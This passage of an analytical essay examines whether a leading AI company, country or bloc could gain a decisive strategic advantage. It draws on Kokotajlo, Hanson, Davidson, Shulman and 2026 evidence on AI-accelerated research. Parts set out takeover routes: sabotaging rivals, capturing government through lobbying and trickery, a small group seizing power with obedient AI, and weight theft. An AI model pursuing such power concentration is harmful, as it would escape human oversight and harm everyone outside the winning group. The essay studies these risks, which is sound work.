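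Hanson had assumed that the lead a first mover gets shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. Kokotajlo said this was true of the lead it *needs*, but argued that the lead it gets might not shrink as much, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which he did not expect to become 10 or 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had agents inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain had failed to hoard its industrial techniques, he added, but it would have had to keep a whole economy's secrets for 30 years, while a company would have to keep only its own, for perhaps three.

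He also denied that a winner has to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which Hanson had treated as part of any takeover. A project that keeps its discoveries secret can use them along with everything the others publish. Suppose 100 projects each make 10 discoveries a year, and all but one publish them. The secretive project can use 1,000 new discoveries a year, while each of the others can use 990. Its lead grows every year even though it makes only 1% of the discoveries.

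He imagines a one-year lead that shrinks to six months partway through the transition. He says six months would then be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but his own conversion gives 5 to 50 years. Six months would be worth 30 industrial-era years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was in that era.

Several readers disputed the historical comparison. One argued that Germany in 1939 would have run out of fuel in the world of 1910, which could not have supplied the oil, steel and munitions its army needed. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe first and used the industry there. The reader doubted that this industry could have kept the tanks moving, and Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right. The same reader also pointed to the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Most of the serious weapons in the country came from the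 war with the Soviet Union in the 1980s, so the United States was perhaps a generation ahead, but the war still ended in political defeat.

An AI company would have a worse supply problem than a country would. Another reader observed that an aircraft manufacturer sent back 30 years would lack the materials and components that other firms make for it. The comparison should therefore be with one company from the future, and it is very unclear whether such a company could conquer anything by itself. Stealing the leader's secrets might not help its rivals much. Engineers had 30 years to understand a stolen industrial design, but 0.3 years might be too short to learn to use someone else's code well.

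Christiano's own objection was that a project that refused to sell its inventions would have fewer resources than competitors that sold theirs. Firms let others use their inventions because the income pays for more inventions. The project's scientific secrets would not give it chips or electricity. He accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as growth sped up, but he thought a company's situation was different.

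Kokotajlo answered that investors can support an unprofitable project for years, as Google's parent company then did with DeepMind. But in an economy growing that quickly, investors who put their money into a project with no sales would soon be poor compared with everyone else. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to fund a project that kept its discoveries secret. This seems the strongest version of his argument, since the winner would be a state programme whose budget grew with the national economy.

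### The flaw in the argument

Kokotajlo changed his mind for a reason other than these objections. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published in January 2021, he wrote that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead: the number of discoveries the leader has that its rivals lack, and the time its rivals need to catch up.

After three years, the secretive project among the 100 has 30 discoveries that nobody else has. But each of the others gains access to 990 new discoveries a year, so they will match the leader's current total in about 11 days. Although the leader's advantage in discoveries has grown steadily, its lead in time is still negligible.

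Faster progress shortens the time a leader's secrets keep it ahead. If rivals gain 10 discoveries a year, 30 secrets keep the leader ahead for three years. If everyone works ten times as fast, the same 30 secrets last about four months, and the leader needs 300 to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compares competing AI projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries secret and relies on its own work. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, the distance between the cars grows only slightly, and the second car soon needs much less than three seconds to reach the first car's position.

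Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through the transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. When a reader said the essay's main claim survived, Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage remained possible. But he thought the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because a strong force works against such an advantage when many parties share in the progress.

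This correction gives a reason for lead times to shrink along with doubling times, which Hanson's post does not. If most progress is public, a fixed stock of secrets gives a shorter lead as everything speeds up. But most progress might not be public. In Kokotajlo's example without the wind, the lead stays at three seconds while both cars keep accelerating. In economic terms, the leader would gain more and more doublings from the same head start.

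*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a more recent model with two measures of time that are easy to confuse in the same way. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and catch-up time is the number of months the leader could stop work and still be ahead. Suppose the leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, and the follower now works at twice the pace the leader did then. The calendar lag is six months, but if the leader stopped, the follower could catch up in three. The L in the formula for passing half of world output is closer to catch-up time, so a published gap of six months between two AI systems may overstate how long the leader is safe from its rival.

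Kokotajlo gave up only part of the argument. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if a project could keep it, and that leads of that length were reasonably common. He also thought Christiano had pictured the wrong kind of contest, because a corporation would not have to fight the United States if it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, all made more effective by AI.

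His remaining case for a single corporation depends on how unevenly the research is spread. He guessed that a decisive advantage would be likely if one corporation made 30% of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. His car example helps to check this. If a project makes 30% of its progress through its own secret work and its rivals have only the published 70%, it gains about five months of lead every year. At 10%, it gains about 40 days. After two years, the project at 30% would be about ten months ahead. That lead would amount to at least 30 years of industrial-era progress if the world were moving at least 35 times as fast as it did then, and 35 is within Christiano's range of 10 to 100. But the calculation assumes that the rivals have no secrets of their own, and any they had would reduce the lead.

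## Whether accelerating growth lets the leader outgrow everyone

In Kokotajlo's comparison, the second car stays three seconds behind the first while the distance between them keeps growing. Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, he asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost everything simply because it was ahead when growth began to accelerate.

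### Davidson's equation

Davidson starts from ordinary growth, in which countries double their output roughly every 30 years. If they all grow at the same percentage rate, their shares of world output don't change. An American economy eight times as large as Britain's, for example, would still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both the mental and physical work people do now. An economy today cannot easily turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI, it could spend that output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more of them. He thinks growth would then become superexponential, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

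His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, Y(t) is its output after t years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. (This is Roodman's equation with B set to 1 and no random shocks.) Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1, the follower starts with 0.5, and k is 0.02. The leader initially grows at 2% a year and the follower at 1%.

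| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.98 | 51 |

The leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, so something would have to stop the process before then. But by year 49 the follower's share of their combined output has fallen from a third to 2%, even though its own output has nearly doubled and nobody has taken anything from it.

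The follower's lag in years never changes, because it follows the same path 50 years later. In Davidson's more realistic example, the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of about 3%, that puts the leader 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may eventually be possible.

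How fast the leader pulls away depends on how strongly growth responds to size. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from the historical record, well below Davidson's 1. With B at 0.55, a leader that started twice as large as the follower and has grown 50-fold is about 19 times the follower's size, compared with 51 times when B is 1. The gap still widens without limit, but more slowly.

Larger economies did not pull ahead in this way during past accelerations. China's economy was far larger than Britain's in 1820, so if each country's growth had depended on its own output, China would have grown faster. Instead, Britain grew faster because it had better methods, and its neighbours caught up by learning them. The equation leaves out both effects by treating each economy as isolated.

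### Trade and supply chains

Davidson drops that assumption himself. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, the growth of each depends on their combined output, so the advantage goes to the largest trading bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output. If every country got AGI at once and the United States refused to trade, the rest of the world, with the other 75%, would outgrow it. Under Davidson's equation, the American share would fall below 5% by the time the rest of the world had grown tenfold.

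He also does not think the United States could increase its share of world output by negotiating trade with other countries one at a time. A country that would shrink towards nothing without trade cannot demand much. The natural deal would divide the gains so that everyone's share stayed constant. A century of American trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can go it alone. Davidson suggests that an AI lead might take the United States past that point, since an eightfold rise like Britain's would bring its share to about 72%, but Britain's rise from 1760 to 1870 would bring it only to about 43%. A coalition might already have enough. Davidson's rounded shares for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, which is barely over half, and only at market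 exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, the American share alone is about ten percentage points lower.

Even a bloc with more than half of world output would depend on others for some essential goods, especially chips. Davidson guesses that suddenly ending trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but he thinks a determined leader could accept this. Recovering would take about 1.6 doublings, which is about 19 months for an economy that doubles every year and little more than three weeks for one that doubles every two weeks. The leader could also withdraw gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. Or it could use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

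This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. Suppose a leader with 55% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while everyone else lost half of theirs. Its share would fall to 45%, making the rest of the world the larger bloc. Which side loses more depends on who controls the goods that are hardest to replace, and output totals do not show that.

### Copying and the effort to prevent it

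Davidson is least sure about the effect of copying. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. Followers can learn from a leader's products and publications what the leader had to discover. AI models are hard to protect, and phones, chips and robots may be harder still, because anyone who buys one can take it apart.

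He also expects much of the new technology to be made abroad from the start. AGI would give the leader a huge supply of mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor. Most of those are outside the United States, so many of the first advanced robots would be built in other countries, as in his example of the German factories, and would then build the next generation there.

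An American government could forbid AI companies to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, but both sides benefit from these sales. The sales also teach other foreigners something about how to make the product. Sellers have no reason to take this into account, so they will keep making deals that raise American output while lowering America's future share of world output. To outgrow everyone, the government would have to block those deals or charge foreigners for what they learned, which would take very impressive coordination. Davidson thinks many Americans would also object to making the whole world, including themselves, poorer in order to dominate other democracies.

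Whether followers can copy fast enough to keep pace with faster growth depends largely on how good their AI is. If it is nearly as good as the leader's, AI should speed up copying as well as invention. If not, the leader's advantage could grow even without an export ban.

The precedent that a breakaway would set could also deter a bloc, much as it deters the conspirators in Bostrom's argument. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of output formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. After seven such rounds, only two people would remain in the bloc.

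Davidson thinks this obstacle could fail in several ways. People stage coups despite the risk of being overthrown later, and AI might make binding promises possible. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, could hold a bloc together when no smaller group within it has a comparable cause. And if one country pulls ahead, its government can stop parts of its own economy from breaking away.

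He concludes that a country or bloc probably could outgrow the world, but that it would have to make a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. According to Forethought's short summary, the leader would succeed "only if it was trying hard to do so". He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc if it got ahead. He also considers a small group that seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI systems to run the government, since such a group might want dominance more than prosperity.

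### Resources in space

A leader might also grow by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output about a billionfold, unless it ran out of raw materials first. Davidson treats this as a separate argument because it does not require superexponential growth.

It is hard to explain why a country with 60% of world output would get more than 60% of the solar system. Other countries would know that losing the race could leave them powerless, so they would have strong reasons to claim a share or interfere. Davidson leaves open whether the leader could still take nearly everything, which might happen if the first to arrive had a large advantage or if the leader could convincingly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty on Earth.

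But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reaches them, the others can catch up. If the leader has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, the others will still have far fewer resources after they match its technology. Similarly, on a smaller scale, European settlers took land in North America and Australia while they had a military and economic advantage, and their descendants kept it after other countries had learned the same techniques.

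### A company with a trillion dollars of robots

Davidson describes two stages by which a single company could outgrow the world. The company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might do this by automating AI research before its rivals, making rapid progress, and using the results to attract enough investment to buy most of the world's AI chips. It could prolong the monopoly by lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. Once AI does far more mental work than people do, the company controls nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

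The leading company cannot just buy half of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital, so it has to build factories and robots that can make more factories and robots before a rival develops comparable AI. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and then has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion (2⁹ trillion), more than everyone else has.

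The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The table gives the longest doubling time that would let the company pass $400 trillion before its monopoly ended, assuming the rest of the world added nothing.

| Time left before a rival catches up | Doubling time needed, starting from $1 trillion | Starting from $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 days | 9 days |
| 6 months | 21 days | 17 days |
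| 9 months | 32 days | 26 days |
| 2 years | 85 days | 69 days |

Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, so he bet against the company.

He later added a note saying that his analysis had started at the wrong moment. The company's mental advantage might not end when rivals reach AGI, because by then its own AI may be far better. He now thinks the relevant technology is whatever the company has after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without many more chips. Those systems might design machines that double much faster than once a year. He writes that this makes success "more plausible", but the essay still calls it unlikely.

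A company has one advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up. But it would need cooperation from firms that know how to build physical things. A supplier such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with a rival. The government might also step in. Davidson's arithmetic leaves out both suppliers' bargaining power and government intervention.

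### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A software intelligence explosion would need AI to accelerate its own development, and by late 2026 there was some evidence on whether it does. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what to measure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when

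(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic progress is measured by how much less computing a developer needs to reach a given score.

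They set the return to research at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling research effort therefore eventually doubles efficiency, which raises the index by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which means each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a gain of 9% a point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points.

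The conclusion that the loop is still too weak could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. But they cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that figure is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which a 9% gain exceeds. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

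Two months later, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and employs Cunningham, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a central estimate of 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

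Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025.

The estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR offered two ways measurement could explain Anthropic's apparent speedup. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A real speedup relative to the rest of the industry would be an early sign of one project pulling away.

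Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). So at least one developer is already trying to keep the causes of its acceleration from spreading, which is the kind of effort Davidson's argument requires.

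Anthropic's public estimate was lower at first. In an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

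### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when everyone works faster, which raises the estimate to about tenfold.

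Her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. Those using its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If their estimates are accurate, this doubling would meet Cunningham's condition as long as the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5.

But such answers are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The amount of code merged is also poor evidence. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

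OpenAI's staff seem to value their tools less highly. In a survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents raise productivity about 1.7-fold. The two companies may differ, and people may answer the two questions differently, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 shows that surveys are weak evidence.

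OpenAI's other measurements are more direct. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to the research. At least two leading developers have seen AI take on more of the work, so more than one project is benefiting.

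None of this shows whether the acceleration will sustain itself. Anthropic kept adding staff and computing power throughout, so a doubled pace does not meet Cunningham's definition, which holds those inputs fixed. Cotra's own assumptions also imply that further acceleration will be much harder. To double the overall pace again, researchers would have to work roughly 30 to 50 times as fast as they did without AI, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI might deliver that speedup quickly, since the reported gains have been rising fast and METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's results similarly but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

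### From AI research to the whole economy

Davidson's equation describes output, but AI research could accelerate for some time without raising output much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI may become superhuman at optimising code, where a computer can check the result at once, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

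Even a narrow acceleration may be brief. Suppose training a model depends on two kinds of algorithm and AI can improve only one. Once that one is very efficient, the other takes up nearly all the computing, and further improvements to the first barely matter. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt, and it would help a leader much less than the sustained acceleration in Davidson's equation.

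Higher output could keep the process going by paying for more chips and data, but there is little sign of this yet across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

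The AI companies' own revenue did seem to be accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But growth in the total can speed up even if no company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic made up more of it. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it made up most of the total. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic grew about 47%, a rate of less than fivefold a year.

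## What copying software does to a lead

Anthropic could grow by almost half in a quarter partly because it sells work done by software. A law firm growing that fast would have to hire and train thousands of people, but an AI company can run more copies of its existing model if it can get the chips.

In earlier transitions, expansion was slow because farmers had to raise children to work new land and mill owners had to train mechanics. Once one AI system can do a job, a second one that does it equally well costs only the hardware it runs on. Copying can therefore extend a leader's advantage, but it can also eliminate that advantage if a rival obtains the system, because the rival can copy it just as cheaply.

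### The first emulation team

Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, imagined how the first team to emulate a human brain would fare. He argued that nobody would try while a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, because no group with that much money would believe the project was feasible. Once the price fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their mistakes. Eventually one would produce a sane, cooperative emulation, and the news would bring enormous investment into the race. Hanson could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected competitors to adopt the successful approach rather than start again. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

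The leader would then have to make its emulations cheaper. Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily, and further savings to come more slowly through many small improvements. The team would start selling once an emulation cost much less than the wages of some profession. Selling might cause more leaks, but the revenue would be too large to resist. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product, and the first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell one or to make one cheaply. The winners could earn trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson did not expect anyone to take over.

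A one-year lead may not be short, though. If a firm with 0.1% of world output doubled its output every month while everyone else grew at today's pace, it would produce more than half of world output after ten months. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on most of that year passing before fast growth begins, while emulations are still expensive and few people use them.

The economist James Miller gave a reason to expect such a slow start. In his scenario, a group with $300 million rents hardware worth about $3 billion for a thousand off-peak hours and proves that it can run an emulation at a tenth of human speed. The emulation has no commercial use, but everyone can see that later ones will be useful as hardware gets cheaper, so rivals would have years of warning. Miller still saw danger, because he expected governments to spend trillions on a race and neglect safety.

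Carl Shulman, later a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, answered Hanson the same day in a post called *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He argued that once an emulation costs less than an engineer's wage, the leading project's cheapest new engineer is another copy of one it already has. The copy can run at high speed while it learns a new subject, and then the project can duplicate it many times. Shulman imagined someone who could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether Hanson really thought the copies could not write a superhuman AI within a month. They would do about 83 million years of work in that time.

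### Hardware as the limit

Shulman thought that hardware would replace skilled people as the main limit on research. He defined three quantities that give a simple equation:

ds/dt = h·e(s)

Here s is the number of researcher-years the project has spent improving its emulations, and h is the amount of hardware it has. The function e(s) is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run, given what the project has learned so far.

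If e grows in proportion to s, then s doubles at regular intervals. If e grows only with the square root of s, because the easy improvements run out, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If e grows faster than s, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the project has an intelligence explosion.

Strictly, under the equation, more hardware speeds up every stage equally, whatever the shape of e, so a project with ten times the hardware reaches any given level in a tenth of the time. Shulman drew a sharper contrast, concluding that a project with little hardware might slow to a crawl while one with ten times as much could improve explosively. A rival that learned everything the leader knew today, but had only a tenth of its hardware, would need ten months to match the leader's next month of progress. It could keep up only if the leader's discoveries kept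 leaking.

Shulman suggested two ways for the leader to get the hardware. A government could give its project a large share of the country's server farms. A private firm could pay for it by selling music, books or games made by its emulations, while hiding who made them and keeping the emulations on its own computers. He thought secrecy would be necessary, since any government that found out would take over the technology.

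Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". The leader cannot rent out a copy that is working on the leader's own research, so the copy's true cost is the wage it could have earned. Cheap emulations make their owner rich, but anyone else with money can invest in research too. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that as long as only one team knew how to make cost-effective emulations, its research spending would achieve far more than anyone else's, and that selling the technology would end this advantage.

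Hanson's argument works if the leader rents out its best copies to everyone, including its rivals. If it keeps them for itself, its rivals cannot buy equally good workers at any price. AI developers now do some of both. For example, a rival's engineers can pay to use Anthropic's public models, but only Anthropic's staff can use its most capable internal model.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without understanding how they worked, and he thought that anyone who understood them well enough to do that could also make them smarter. The leader would then gain better researchers as well as more of them, and Hanson's account mostly leaves out the gain in quality.

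### Copies as one organisation

Copies might also work together more closely than people do. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would each accept deletion to further the group's aims.

A project could build a loyal workforce by saving a copy of a person it trusts. It would test other copies of that person in staged situations and inspect their software for signs of disloyalty. It could then run as many copies of the saved version as its hardware allowed. Experience might gradually change their values, so the project would delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one. Billions of copies could then staff an army, a civil service and a police force without their values diverging.

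Shulman expected this arrangement to be very productive. The project could save a worker at its most alert and start a new copy in that state for every short task, so that no worker was tired or bored. It could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would object to these methods. If competition pushed wages down to the price of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let superorganisms outbid other emulations for computers.

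People might agree to this without holding very unusual beliefs. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He adds that a soldier willing to die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life.

Such a group would also be harder to deter. Suppose a country could destroy its enemy but would lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. Shulman argues that this loss, catastrophic for ordinary people, would be no worse for a superorganism than routine deletion, because the survivors could replace the lost members as they built more hardware. Nuclear deterrence, one of the main obstacles to economic or military domination, would then be much weaker. But human leaders who employed such copies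 would still risk their own lives.

Hanson was sceptical of all this in 2008, observing that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He argued more fully in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and business have both produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, which suggests that shared values become harder to maintain as a group grows. People who share goals can also still coordinate badly and obstruct one another.

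Constant deletion also limits how skilled the copies can become. Copies that spend a long time on different jobs become good at them, but there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the group allows only brief copies of a single version, it has to choose one that is fairly good at everything and probably worse than a specialist at each task. Hanson thought that ordinary contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits Shulman described. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He concluded that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but saw no reason to expect one that covered the world.

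Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, nevertheless resembles Shulman's picture in some respects. Most emulations are copies that end after a short task, and employers usually copy whole teams together. But many teams and owners compete, and no single group is in charge.

Hanson's objections seem strong against the idea that evolution leads to one world-spanning superorganism, but weaker against a single project trying to grow without losing control of its workforce. In Williamson's model of a firm, each layer loses a tenth of what it receives, so only 53% of what the leaders intended reaches the sixth layer. If copies with the same goals reduced the loss at each layer to 1%, 94% would get there. Shared goals would not prevent misunderstandings, though, so the loss might not fall that far.

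Today's AI developers can also avoid part of the merging problem by training the next version of a model on records of what many copies have done, which nobody knows how to do with people. But developers cannot yet be sure what goals a model has, and every copy would share any fault in them. Shulman's argument requires goals that the project has tested and can rely on.

Superorganisms could also make agreements between rivals easier. Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other sending joint teams of copies to inspect both territories. Resetting the inspectors to an earlier saved version afterwards could let them report violations without taking military secrets home. Several powers might combine into a world government in this way, which would greatly concentrate power but would not be a takeover by one project.

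### How AI developers copy one another

Rivals can copy an AI system or the methods behind it. In 2017 researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network OpenAI then used for its GPT models. A developer can also help rivals without publishing any code. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and included a graph showing how its performance improved with more computing power. Davidson, in Forethought's essay, thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published both the model and its method. Davidson describes R1 as a copy of American training techniques with improvements.

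Employees take methods with them when they leave, as Samuel Slater did when he sailed for America. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where both companies are based, generally does not let employers stop their workers from joining a competitor.

A third method is distillation, in which a rival sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In 2023 a Stanford team did this for less than $600, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. The team started from a model that Meta had already trained, which saved most of the work. Answers alone may transfer a model's style better than its abilities. Davidson is more concerned about records of how an AI works through a long task, since a rival could train on every step. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

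A rival might also steal the model itself. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. The thief does not have to know how the developer trained the model. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody put them on a public file-sharing network within about a week.

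Finally, some developers publish their models' weights. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot do this with many of their best models, and OpenAI did it with two smaller ones in August 2025. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, and the developer cannot take it back.

Followers can sometimes catch up with an older leading model with far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-5 less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of the reduction came from copying and how much from Moonshot's own better methods.

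### Whether automation would stop the leaks

One reader of *Outside View of Singularity* thought private servers would keep an AI's code from rivals, and that tamper-proof hardware could protect it even inside robots. Shulman pointed to Google and the hedge fund Renaissance, which had kept technical secrets for at least months. Military organisations have often kept secrets longer when their staff believed in the cause. He thought the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, and that it protected its secrets from the Nazis much better.

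Hanson answered that human projects leak far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, which keeps their leads smaller. He said he had never claimed that secrets were impossible to keep. By the same reasoning, an AI project that stopped leaking could get a much larger lead than any firm or country had in the industrial era.

Replacing human researchers with AI would probably stop some leaks. Fewer people would understand the methods, so rivals would have fewer people to hire or bribe. The AI researchers would not go to conferences, and the project could reset them after each task so they remembered nothing. But information could still leak through several channels that do not depend on human researchers.

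| Channel | What the rival gets | Effect of replacing human researchers with AI |
|---|---|---|
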